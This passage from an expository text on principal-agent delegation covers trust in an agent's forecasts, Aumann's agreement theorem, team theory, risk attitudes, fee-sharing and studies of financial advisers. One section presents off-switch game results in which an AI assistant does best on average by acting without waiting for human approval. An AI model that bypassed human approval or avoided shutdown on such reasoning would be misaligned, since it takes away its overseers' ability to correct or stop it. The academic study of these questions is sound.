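It is also not enough for the principal to trust the agent's probabilities for individual events. Dorst and colleagues constructed a case with three states, to which the principal assigns probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. The agent has one of three sets of beliefs, and the principal doesn't know which. If she learns that the agent gives an event at least a certain probability, she gives it at least that probability too, and the same holds for conditional probabilities. A gamble pays 29 in the first state and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The agent expects to gain 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on its beliefs, so it is sure to accept, but the principal expects to lose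 0.26. Total trust rules this out because it applies to estimates of any quantity, including payoffs.

### Trusting an agent on one question

Few agents deserve trust on every question. Dorst and colleagues point out that a person would defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. If the agent will decide only one kind of question, delegation can be right under a much weaker condition than trust on every question.

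*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* shows this with bets on rain. A ticket costs *x* and pays 1 if it rains. The principal thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain. The agent has the same utilities and will estimate the chance at either 60 or 40 percent. The principal considers the agent far too cautious. She is sure it will rain if the agent says 60 percent and stay dry if the agent says 40. The table gives her expected gain at four prices.

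| Price of ticket | She decides alone | The agent decides | She hears the forecast, then decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Delegating is never worse for the principal than deciding alone at any price, so she should delegate even if she doesn't know what the price will be. Yet she would disagree with some of the agent's choices. For example, at a price of 0.90, an agent who thinks the chance of rain is 60 percent turns down a ticket that she would be certain to profit from if she knew the forecast.

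This works only because the bets are about rain alone. Suppose someone offers a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry, costs 0.30, and is void unless the agent's forecast is 60 percent. An agent with that forecast thinks there is a 40 percent chance of dry weather and buys the ticket, but the principal is sure the ticket will lose. She trusts the agent about rain, but not about how rain relates to the agent's own forecasts.

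As the last column shows, she does best by hearing the forecast and then deciding for herself, if she has time. A blog post based on the same theory, *local trust*, describes a slightly overconfident forecaster, Alice. A listener who starts at 40 percent moves to 70 percent after Alice says 75. Letting Alice choose the bets is better for the listener than relying on the initial 40 percent, but using 70 is better still. A patient who knows their own medical history can similarly add to a doctor's estimate.

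In the till example, the engineer installs an update if he thinks its chance of failure is below 9.1 percent. An owner who would otherwise skip these updates expects to gain from delegating if she thinks fewer than 9.1 percent of the updates he installs will fail. Delegating can therefore benefit her even if he is overconfident. Suppose he gives some updates a 5 percent chance of failure. If 8 percent of them fail, she gains an average of 1.2 per update, but if 12 percent fail, she loses an average of 3.2.

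### Whether a disagreement can survive conversation

The owner and the engineer could also tell each other their estimates. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same prior can't hold different probabilities for an event if those probabilities are common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

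The proof starts with the smallest event, *C*, that is common knowledge between the owner and the engineer. His information divides *C* into pieces, and he must put the chance of failure at 5 percent in every piece, or his estimate would not be common knowledge. So the chance of failure within *C* is 5 percent. Her information divides *C* differently, but by the same reasoning the chance within *C* is 15 percent. Their shared prior can give only one chance of failure within *C*, so the two estimates can't both be common knowledge.

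The owner and the engineer can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann shows this with an example that can be adapted to their case. There are four equally likely states, the update fails in states 1 and 4, and the true state is 1. The engineer learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, so he puts the chance of failure at 1/2 either way. The owner learns only that the state isn't 4, so she puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, but the owner can't rule out state 3, in which the engineer wouldn't know whether her estimate was 1/3 or 1. If she announces 1/3 and he replies that his estimate is still 1/2, she can rule out state 3, because in that state her announcement would have lowered his estimate to 0. She then moves to 1/2 as well.

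In Aumann's other illustration, two people want to know the chance that a coin will come up heads, and both start by thinking every possible bias equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and moves to an estimate of 2/3, and the other gets tails and moves to 1/3. When they exchange estimates, each can infer the other's toss, and both settle on 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other has tossed the coin, they may still disagree after the first exchange, but continued exchanges will bring them to agreement.

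Agreement between a principal and an agent doesn't guarantee that they have used all their information. Suppose two people each see a different one of two flipped fair coins and have to give the probability that the coins match. Both say 50 percent and learn nothing from hearing each other's answer, although together they have enough information to know whether the coins match.

The theorem assumes that both people start with the same prior, update it correctly, and know how the other gets information. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people's probabilities should differ only when their information differs, which amounts to saying that they should have the same prior. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily", and that this might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view. He didn't think it was conclusive, because each person may suspect the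 other of systematic errors in reasoning. If the owner and the engineer still estimate 15 and 5 percent after a long and honest exchange, they probably have different priors, or at least one of them is reasoning badly or suspects that the other is. The owner can't assume in any of these cases that his estimate reflects better information.

### Teams that cannot share everything

Conversation takes time, and an agent may know far more than it can pass on. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied this problem in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They define a team as a group whose members want the same result but observe different things, and must each act on what they observe. Each member needs a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation, and the best set of rules gives the group the highest expected payoff. The best rule for one member depends on the rules the others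 follow.

A team can therefore get stuck with bad rules that no member can improve alone. Marschak and Radner called such rules person-by-person satisfactory. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives an example that fits this description. A warehouse robot proposes to pull an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound, which the human operator can't see, and only the operator knows how much she cares about accidents compared with speed. The two share one payoff. The robot can go ahead, or it can ask the operator, which lowers the payoff by 100. If it asks, she can let it proceed or stop it at no further penalty.

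For this operator, the retrieval is worth 430 on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the bracket is faulty, so she values the retrieval at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If she sticks to this estimate whatever the robot does, she will let it proceed even when it asks. Asking would then lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, even when it detects a faulty bracket, and the load falls. But if both understood that the robot asks only when the bracket is faulty, she would stop it every time it asked. Her expected payoff would rise from 49 to 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 100 = 271.

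The robot doesn't know her values and thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that she is this kind of operator. Even so, asking whenever the bracket is faulty would raise the expected payoff by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. The loss occurs because she doesn't treat the question as information. Tong finds that repetition can help because the operator learns from accidents or comes to recognize what a request means.

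### Off-switch games with private information

The same reasoning applies to whether an AI system will let people turn it off. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the system can take an action, shut itself down, or wait for a human to approve the action or switch the system off. The human and the system share a payoff, but only the human knows what it is. If the human is rational and has all the information the system has, the system never gains by bypassing her.

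In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the system knows. They kept the shared payoff and assumed that the human is rational, that asking her carries no penalty, that the game lasts one round, and that both parties know its structure, including the prior. Even then, the best pair of policies can require the system to act without asking.

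In their example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code written for one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth as follows.

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
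| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and to approve on version 2.0, where the average is 2. The expected payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues found that no other pair of policies does as well. If the assistant could tell the human whether the code is legacy or modern, she could make every decision herself, and the expected payoff would be (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2.

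More generally, they proved that always waiting is among the best policies if the assistant's observations add nothing to what the human knows, and that never waiting is among the best if the human's observations add nothing to what the assistant knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the best assistant wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a human who sees only the first digit of the version number does best with an assistant that always waits. If she can see the full number, the best assistant acts on its own for one of the two types of code, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send her a limited message can also make it wait less.

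Within the model, an assistant that doesn't wait does what is best for the human on average, so these results are not evidence that it harms her. Garber and colleagues reply that the model's payoff may omit some of what people want, so a system that maximizes it while avoiding shutdown could be a concern. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### Agreeing for different reasons

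Differences in belief can also hide differences in utility. Suppose the owner's new engineer minds a failed update three times as much as she does, giving it a utility of −300. His break-even probability of failure is 10/310, or about 3.2 percent. He thinks the chance of failure is 5 percent, so he refuses to install the update. The owner, who still thinks the chance is 15 percent, approves. But if he tells her about the successful test and she lowers her estimate to 5 percent, she will want the update and he still won't. Sharing information ends their agreement because it removes the difference in belief that was offsetting their difference in utility.

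In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls agreement of this general kind spurious unanimity. People are spuriously unanimous if they prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country considering a bridge to a richer, rapidly modernizing neighbor. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest treasure that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing else. Mongin argues that an international organization should not treat their unanimous support as a reason to pay for the bridge.

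In Mongin's formal version, one person prefers outcome *c* and thinks an event has a 70 percent chance, while another prefers outcome *d* and gives the event 30 percent (the figures are illustrative). One act leads to *c* if the event occurs and to *d* if it doesn't, and another act does the reverse. Both people choose the first act because each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of bringing the outcome they prefer. Mongin shows that under Savage's axioms, if two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, any difference in their probabilities creates infinitely many such cases.

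These two would disagree under full information, so a principal could discover the conflict by asking which outcome the agent prefers. That question wouldn't reveal how the new engineer differs from her, because he ranks a working update, an untouched till and a failed update in the same order as she does. A record of matching decisions wouldn't reveal it either, if the same offsetting differences produced each match. She would have to ask for his estimate of the chance of failure as well as his decision, and check whether she would make the same decision at that estimate.

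Agreement about probabilities can also mislead. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that they know contains many black balls and few white ones, putting the ball back afterward. Each sees only their own draw. An observer asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even, and both say odd. Only someone who had drawn a white ball would say odd, so the observer should conclude that both did and that the total is even. If the two people hear each other's answers, they can work this out too, and both will change their minds.

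## Different attitudes to risk

Two people who share all their information and agree on every probability can still choose differently if one is more cautious than the other. Suppose an agent must choose between $40 for certain and a fair coin toss for $100 or nothing, and the money will go to the principal. She is risk neutral, so the toss is worth its average of $50 to her, and she wants him to take it. He chooses as he would for himself, and his utility for an amount of money *x* is √*x*. His certainty equivalent for the toss is $25, as in the earlier example, so he takes the $40. If they knew how the coin would land, they would agree, since both would choose the toss if it wins and the $40 if it loses.

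The agent's caution costs the principal $10 on average. They would disagree about any sure amount between $25 and $50. If the sure amount stays at $40, she is indifferent between it and the toss when the chance of losing the toss is 60 percent, and he is indifferent when it is about 37 percent.

### Measuring caution

In the 1960s Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt each proposed the same measure of how cautious a utility function makes its owner:

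*A(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x)*.

Here *u′* is the slope of the utility function and *u″* is the rate at which the slope changes. Using *u″* alone wouldn't work, because doubling all of someone's utilities doubles *u″* without changing any of their choices. Dividing by *u′* removes the effect of this scaling, and the minus sign makes the measure positive for a cautious person.

The measure gives the price that someone would pay to get rid of a small risk. Take a gamble with mean *m* and variance *σ²*, the average squared distance from the mean. Let *π* be the risk premium, the amount by which the certainty equivalent falls below the mean. If the gamble is small, the utility of the certainty equivalent is about *u(m) − πu′(m)*, and the expected utility of the gamble is about *u(m) + ½σ²u″(m)*. These must be equal, so

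*π ≈ ½σ²A(m)*.

For the square-root agent, *A(x)* is 1/(2*x*), which is 0.01 at $50. A toss between $40 and $60 has a variance of 100, so the formula gives a premium of 50 cents, and the exact figure is 51 cents. The toss between nothing and $100 is too large for the approximation, and the formula gives $12.50, half the true premium of $25.

Pratt proved that one person is at least as cautious as another about every gamble if and only if the first person's *A(x)* is at least as high as the second's at every amount *x*. The square-root agent's *A(x)* falls as *x* grows, so he minds a gamble of fixed size less when he has more money. His relative risk aversion, *x* times *A(x)*, is 1/2 at every amount, so doubling every payoff in a gamble doubles its value to him. He values a coin toss for $10,000 or nothing at $2,500.

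Other people's caution may not depend on how much they have. Economists often represent this kind of caution with exponential utility, as *Against the Odds!* (Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) does in a model of pay. The formula is *u(x) = −exp(−x/T)*, where exp(*y*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *y*, and *T* is the person's risk tolerance in dollars. *A(x)* is then 1/*T* at every amount. Someone with a risk tolerance of $41 also values the toss for $100 at $25.

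### Caution about chances

In these examples an agent is cautious because each extra dollar brings him less utility than the one before. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine two diners, Nate and Kate, whose choices suggest another source of caution. Both can be sure of a table at a mediocre restaurant or take an even chance of getting one at a fashionable restaurant. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant and Kate doesn't. Suppose they both value dinner at the mediocre restaurant at 40, dinner at the fashionable one at 100, and no dinner at 0. Trying the fashionable restaurant then has an expected utility of 50, so these values can't be right for both of them if both maximize expected utility.

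The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory in which they can be. In risk-weighted expected utility theory, a person has a utility function, a set of probabilities, and a rule *r* that converts the chance of doing better into a weight. For a gamble with a probability *p* of the better of two outcomes,

*value = u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))*.

The weight is 0 when the better outcome is impossible and 1 when it is certain. Nate uses *r(p) = p*, which gives expected utility. If Kate uses *r(p) = p²*, an even chance gets a weight of 0.25, so trying the fashionable restaurant is worth 25 to her, less than the 40 she can be sure of. When a gamble has more than two outcomes, she starts with the value of the worst and adds each increase in value from one outcome to the next, multiplied by the weight for the chance of doing at least that well. Since *p²* is the chance that two independent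 tries both succeed, Kate in effect values a gamble at the average value of the worse result from two tries.

An agent who squares chances in this way, and whose utility is the amount of money, also has a certainty equivalent of $25 for the toss for $100. A principal who saw him take the $40 couldn't tell him apart from the square-root agent or the exponential one, but she could by changing the sums. The table gives each agent's choice and his certainty equivalent for the toss.

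| Agent | $40, or a toss for $100 or $0 | $1,040, or a toss for $1,100 or $1,000 | 40 cents, or a toss for $1 or nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square-root utility | $25, declines | $1,049.40, gambles | 25 cents, declines |
| Exponential utility, tolerance $41 | $25, declines | $1,025, declines | 49.7 cents, gambles |
| Linear utility, squared chances | $25, declines | $1,025, declines | 25 cents, declines |

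Adding $1,000 to every outcome makes the square-root agent gamble, because √*x* is nearly straight between 1,000 and 1,100. It doesn't change the exponential agent's choice, but he is almost risk neutral when the stakes are only cents. The agent who squares chances declines all three tosses because the chance of winning is the same each time. So a principal who has seen an agent choose at one level of stakes can't predict his choices at another without knowing why he is cautious.

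People's choices suggest that chances matter in this way. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two problems that Maurice Allais devised in 1953. The first is a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second is a choice between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Most people choose the certain $1 million in the first problem and the chance of $5 million in the second.

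Expected utility theory does not allow this combination. Let the utility of nothing be 0, and let *u*(1) and *u*(5) be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Taking the certain million requires *u*(1) to exceed 0.89*u*(1) + 0.1*u*(5), so 0.11*u*(1) must exceed 0.1*u*(5). Trying for $5 million in the other problem requires the opposite. But someone who has square-root utility and squares the chance of getting at least each amount makes both choices. With amounts in millions, the certain million scores 1 and the alternative scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × (√5 − 1), or 0.992. In the other problem, the chance of $5 million scores 0.022 and the chance of $1 million scores 0.012.

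Whether a principal should mind an agent taking more risk than she would may depend on what she values. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious saver who learns that her financial adviser made an extremely risky bet with her retirement savings, and that it paid off. On Buchak's view, a risk attitude is a strategy for getting what one values, so if the saver values only money, she has lost nothing. But if she dislikes having her savings put at risk, or wants decisions about her life to reflect her own attitude to risk, the bet harmed her even though it made money.

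### Many choices at once

A principal may have many agents who each face the same choice. Suppose 25 agents must each choose between $40 and a coin toss for $100 or nothing, and the tosses are independent. The principal gets $1,000 if they all take the $40, and $1,250 on average if they all gamble. A single toss pays less than $40 half the time, but 25 tosses pay less than $1,000 only if nine or fewer win, which happens about 11.5 percent of the time. With 100 agents, gambling falls short of the safe total less than 2 percent of the time.

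Gambling becomes a better choice as the number of tosses grows because good luck in some tosses tends to offset bad luck in others. Going from one toss to 25 multiplies the average advantage of gambling by 25, from $10 to $250, but multiplies the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, by only five, from $50 to $250.

The principal needn't be risk neutral to want her agents to gamble. If she has the same square-root utility as they do and cares about the total, she values the 25 tosses at about $1,237. If she instead squares chances, she values them at about $1,110. In both cases she would refuse a single toss but wants every agent to accept one, so agents who copied her attitude to a single toss would all choose wrongly for her.

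Exponential utility is an exception, because the certainty equivalent of several independent gambles is then the sum of their separate certainty equivalents. A principal with a risk tolerance of $41 values 25 tosses at 25 × $25 = $625, and would rather have the $1,000. She is unlikely to end up behind, but she gives great weight to the worst of those cases.

Scale also helps less if the gambles tend to succeed or fail together. If a single coin decides all 25, the principal gets $2,500 or nothing, which is the original gamble with larger stakes. She can end up close to this position if her agents all rely on the same forecast.

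Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a similar problem for one client and one adviser. A saver who always picks the safe investment will very probably retire with much less than if she had included some riskier ones. She may be cautious both about each investment and about how much she will have at retirement, and an adviser may be unable to respect both attitudes.

### Executives who wouldn't gamble

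In an Outlook Business interview, *Overconfidence Is Extremely Costly* (2017), the economist Richard Thaler describes teaching executives from a publishing company, each of whom ran a publication such as a magazine or newspaper. He asked whether they would make an investment with an even chance of returning $2 million or losing $1 million. Three of the 22 said yes. The chief executive, who was also in the room, wanted all 22 to invest.

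Making 22 of the investments would gain the company $11 million on average, and if they were independent, the company would lose money overall only about 7 percent of the time. The three that the executives accepted would together gain $1.5 million on average. The chief executive could therefore want every investment made even if he was as cautious as his staff.

Thaler then asked one of the executives why he wouldn't invest. The man replied that success might bring him a pat on the back and perhaps a small bonus, while failure could get him fired. This was a hypothetical question put to one group and retold by their teacher, so it doesn't show how common such refusals are. But it suggests that an agent's caution can come from how an employer rewards success and punishes failure, since even an executive who is risk neutral about money would refuse a gamble on those terms.

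A career concern is an agent's interest in how today's results will affect their future pay and employment. Suppose half of a company's managers are good, and neither the company nor the managers know which. Projects run by good managers succeed 70 percent of the time, and those run by the others succeed 30 percent of the time. The company should then put the chance that a manager is good at 70 percent after a success and 30 percent after a failure. If the manager avoids the project, the company's estimate stays at 50 percent.

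Taking the project leaves a manager's expected reputation unchanged, because success and failure are equally likely. A manager whose future pay rises evenly with reputation has no reason to avoid the project. But if the company fires anyone it considers less than 40 percent likely to be good, failure ends the manager's job, while success brings only a modest improvement. The manager may refuse a project that is good for the company, even though the company draws the correct conclusion from every result.

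Companies may also draw the wrong conclusion from a failure. In another interview, McKinsey Quarterly's *Debiasing the corporation*, Thaler argues that hindsight bias makes managers more reluctant to take risks. A chief executive approves a gamble, it fails for reasons nobody foresaw, and the executive later remembers doubting it all along. Thaler advises employees to get agreement on the goals and assumptions beforehand and write them down. This record can show that a manager made a reasonable decision and was unlucky, but it won't help if the company punishes every failure.

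### Sharing the proceeds

The way a principal pays an agent can also lead them to make the same choices. Ross showed that a fee *f* paid out of a payoff *w* does this if the principal's utility from *w − f* is a positive multiple of the agent's utility from *f*, plus a constant.

Exponential utility allows a simple solution. Let the principal's risk tolerance be *S* and the agent's be *T*. Taking the added constant to be zero, Ross's condition is

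*exp(−(w − f)/S) = k × exp(−f/T)*.

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the fee gives

*f = wT/(S + T) + b*,

where *b* is a fixed payment that depends on *k*. The agent's share of the payoff is his share of the pair's total risk tolerance. Putting this fee into the two utility functions gives

agent's utility = *−exp(−b/T) × exp(−w/(S + T))*

principal's utility = *−exp(b/S) × exp(−w/(S + T))*.

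Both utilities are positive multiples of *−exp(−w/(S + T))*, so the two people rank every gamble as one person with a risk tolerance of *S + T* would. This holds for any fixed payment.

This fee also divides the risk efficiently, because the ratio of the two people's marginal utilities (the value each puts on an extra dollar) is the same, *kT/S*, at every payoff. If the ratio varied, both could gain by trading money in one outcome for money in another.

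Suppose the principal's risk tolerance is $410 and the agent's is $41, and the agent must choose between a sure $40 and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. If they split everything equally, each gets either $20 or a toss for $50. The agent values that toss at $17.81 and declines it, while the principal values it at $24.24 and wants him to take it. If the agent's share is one eleventh, he gets either $3.64 or a toss he values at $4.29, so he gambles. The principal gets either $36.36 or a toss she values at $42.94, so she agrees. The rule reduces the agent's share until his part of the gamble is small enough for him to accept.

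Sharing one gamble among several people can therefore make it acceptable when repeating it for one person does not. Someone with a risk tolerance of $41 would refuse the toss for $100 no matter how many times it was offered. But if four such people split it, each would value their quarter at $10.62, which is more than their $10 share of the $40.

When the principal is risk neutral, her risk tolerance is in effect infinite and the agent's efficient share is zero. She pays him a flat fee and bears all the risk herself, which leaves him no financial reason to choose either well or badly. To give him a reason to choose well, she must expose him to some risk. For an agent with square-root utility, one fee that meets Ross's condition is the solution to *w = f + 99√f*. It pays him nothing if the payoff is 0, 16 cents if it is $40, and $1 if it is $100. The fee rises more than proportionally with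 the payoff, which offsets the curvature of his utility function, so he takes the toss. But the fee is inefficient because the toss costs the principal 50 cents in fees on average, and the agent values those fees at only 25 cents.

No fee can make a risk-neutral principal and an agent who squares chances agree about every gamble. Suppose the agent's utility is the amount of the fee, and the fee is too small for the principal to care about. The principal is indifferent between $40 and a 40 percent chance of $100. If the agent gets $1 for a payoff of $100 and nothing for a payoff of 0, he must get 0.4² × $1 = 16 cents for a payoff of $40 to be indifferent too. By the same reasoning, the fee must rise with the square of the payoff. But he then values a toss between $40 and $100 at 16 + 0.25 × 84 = 37 cents, which is what he would get for a sure payoff of about $61. The principal values the toss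 at $70, so if the alternative were $65 for certain, she would choose the toss and he would choose the $65.

Corgnet and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment on how people respond to risky pay. They asked participants for the lowest fixed payment they would accept alongside different rates of pay for results, and simplified the task so that hidden information and the principal's attitude to risk couldn't affect the answers. Standard theory predicts that more risk makes it more expensive to motivate a risk-averse agent through pay for results. The experiment supported this, and found the same trade-off among people who were risk seeking overall. Expected utility theory doesn't predict that second finding, but rank-dependent utility theory does. Someone who gives extra weight to the chance of a good result may welcome a gamble, but their concave utility function makes further risk less and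 less attractive. For two outcomes, rank-dependent utility theory uses the same formula as Buchak's theory.

### How people choose for others

Human agents are usually more cautious than a risk-neutral principal. Clatterbuck and colleagues review experiments in which people choose for themselves. In a 2002 study, Charles Holt and Susan Laury offered participants ten choices between a lottery that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize in each lottery rose from 10 percent in the first choice to 100 percent in the last. A risk-neutral person picks the safer lottery four times before switching, and someone with square-root utility picks it six times. Depending on the condition, 56 to 81 percent of participants were risk averse, 13 to 29 percent were risk neutral and 6 to 15 percent were risk seeking.

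Holt and Laury put typical relative risk aversion at about 0.3 to 0.5, and square-root utility is at the top of that range. Someone at 0.3 would value the toss for $100 at about $37 and would also take the $40. Holt and Laury offered prizes of a few dollars as well as real prizes 20, 50 and 90 times as large, and participants became more cautious as the stakes rose. In 1980 Hans Binswanger offered farmers in India lotteries with prizes that sometimes exceeded a month's income. Nearly all the farmers were somewhat risk averse, and more so when the stakes were higher.

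An agent might also take more or less risk because the money belongs to someone else, though researchers disagree about whether this happens. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. They found no overall difference between choices for oneself and choices for others, but they did find differences in particular areas. People took more medical risks for themselves than for others, and fewer risks in matters such as personal relationships. In financial decisions, they took less risk for themselves than for others when the options involved gains, and more when they involved losses.

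Another meta-analysis, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), found that people were more cautious for others than for themselves when losses were possible, by a modest 0.33 standard deviations across 14 results. It found no significant difference when only gains were possible. Polman and Wu addressed the same question in *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), after earlier studies had conflicted. They found an average difference of only 0.10 standard deviations, according to Mayiwar's *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (2025).

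Most of the people in these studies were students or members of the public, who don't choose for others professionally. Mayiwar ran four experiments in Norway with 1,337 participants, including financial advisers at a trade union and managers at a municipality and a hospital. They chose between a safe and a risky option in a situation related to their work, such as a pension investment or layoffs. There was no consistent difference between those who chose for themselves and those who chose for a client or colleague. In all four experiments, people took more risk when the options were described as losses than when the same options were described as gains. The experiments were too small to detect a difference of 0.10 between choosing for oneself and choosing for someone else reliably, but the results are evidence against a large one.

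Mayiwar's participants made hypothetical choices, which may have affected the results. Eriksen, Kvaløy and Luzuriaga (2020), in *Risk taking on behalf of others*, found that significantly fewer people took high risks with another person's money than with their own. People also chose riskier job offers for themselves than for someone else, but their choices did not differ significantly in a hypothetical lottery. However, Mayiwar notes that Batteux and colleagues found no difference between real and hypothetical decisions across the studies they combined.

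Even if people choose for others as they choose for themselves, their principals may not get what they want. The agent who takes the $40 treats the principal's money as he would his own, so he declines a toss that she would accept. An experiment that compares his choices for himself with his choices for her would find no difference. To find the disagreement, researchers also need data on what each principal wants.

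### Financial advisers and their clients

In *Retail Financial Advice* (2017), Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues studied more than 10,000 Canadian financial advisers and their 800,000 clients. The clients had reported their tolerance for risk, as well as details such as their age and income. The risky share, the fraction of a client's portfolio in stocks, averaged 40 percent for the least risk-tolerant clients and 80 percent for the most risk-tolerant, so advisers did take account of their clients' attitudes.

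But client characteristics together explained only 12 percent of the variation in risky shares. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 30 percent. Moving a client from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed the risky share by 20 percentage points, half the gap between the least and most risk-tolerant clients.

To test whether bold clients simply choose bold advisers, Foerster and colleagues looked at clients who had to switch because their adviser died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved from the mix the old adviser's clients held toward the mix the new adviser's clients held. A change in the clients' own attitudes is unlikely to explain this, because they had not chosen to switch.

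Advisers also seem to pass on their own preferences. In the working-paper version of the study, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) compared clients' portfolios with their advisers' personal ones. After controlling for client characteristics, they found that when one adviser's share of risky assets was 10 percentage points higher than another's, the first adviser's clients had a share only 2.5 points higher, a quarter of the difference between the advisers.

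In the working paper, the researchers also tested whether advisers make people take more risk than they would alone. In 2001 a new registration requirement for advisers took effect everywhere in Canada except Quebec, and the share of affected households using an adviser fell by about a tenth compared with Quebec. The researchers estimated from this change that having an adviser raised the share of a household's investments held in stocks by 30 percentage points. That estimate applies to households whose use of an adviser depended on the new rule, and may not hold for others.

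Advisers aged 60 or over put about 10 percentage points more of their clients' portfolios into risky assets than the youngest advisers did, even though the share of risky assets in advisers' own portfolios didn't rise with age. Foerster and colleagues suggest that advisers near retirement may worry less about their reputations, which would fit the argument about careers. They also point out that stock funds pay higher commissions, and the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

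An adviser's influence on risk may also reflect the adviser's own beliefs. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) found that advisers typically invest their own money as they advise clients to. They trade often, buy funds that have recently done well, and prefer expensive, actively managed funds. Their returns after fees were about as poor as their clients'. In a 2018 draft, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero studied 3,276 advisers with personal portfolios and 488,263 clients. The correlation between an adviser's trading habits and those of the adviser's clients ranged from 0.14 to 0.29, depending on the habit.

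Advisers mostly kept these habits after leaving the industry, which they would have had little reason to do if their only aim had been to persuade clients to buy expensive funds. Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that many advisers sincerely believe in their bad advice, though they don't rule out conflicts of interest for some. An adviser who puts a cautious client heavily into stocks may therefore be more willing to take risks than the client, or may be more optimistic about stocks. The portfolio looks the same either way, but discussing the client's tolerance for risk would correct the mistake only in the first case.

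## Costs that the agent does not bear

An agent who shares the principal's information and attitude to risk can still choose badly for her if she bears most of the losses from his mistakes. Suppose the shop owner hires an outside contractor to maintain the software on her tills. A successful update earns each of them $10,000, hers from extra sales and his from a bonus. A failed update costs her $100,000 in lost business and him $2,000 in unpaid repairs. Leaving the software alone earns and costs them nothing. Both are risk neutral and agree on the chance of failure.

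The contractor and the owner each gain 10 from an update that works, but he loses 2 from one that fails and she loses 100. If they knew whether an update would work, they would always agree on whether to install it. When they don't know, he gains on average from installing it if the chance of failure is below 10/12, or 83 percent, while she gains only if it is below 10/110, or 9 percent. If the chance of failure is 20 percent, he expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 and she expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so he installs an update that she would reject.

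The table shows how his limit changes with the loss he bears.

| Contractor's loss if the update fails | Highest chance of failure he accepts | His choice if he knows the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9% | Installs only working updates |
| 50 | 17% | Installs only working updates |
| 10 | 50% | Installs only working updates |
| 2 | 83% | Installs only working updates |
| 0.1 | 99% | Installs only working updates |

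If he bears any of the loss, he won't install an update that he knows will fail. But when he bears only 2, the other 98 of the owner's loss is an externality. If the proposed updates had failure chances spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, she would lose about 30 per proposal on average by letting him decide, so she would do better to ban updates altogether.

Some externalities lead to disagreement even under full information. Korinek and Balwit imagine Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is increasing political polarization, and changes nothing. He accepts this result, so he and the people it harms disagree about outcomes. The contractor's case is different because he and the owner always lose together.

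### When the cost falls on outsiders

Suppose a failed update leaks customers' card details. The owner and the contractor each lose 2, and the customers lose 98 between them. The owner and the contractor both break even at an 83 percent chance of failure, so they agree on every update. At a 20 percent chance of failure, each expects to gain 7.6, or 15.2 together, while the customers expect to lose 19.6. If everyone's money counts equally, the update is worth installing only when the chance of failure is below 20/122, or 16 percent.

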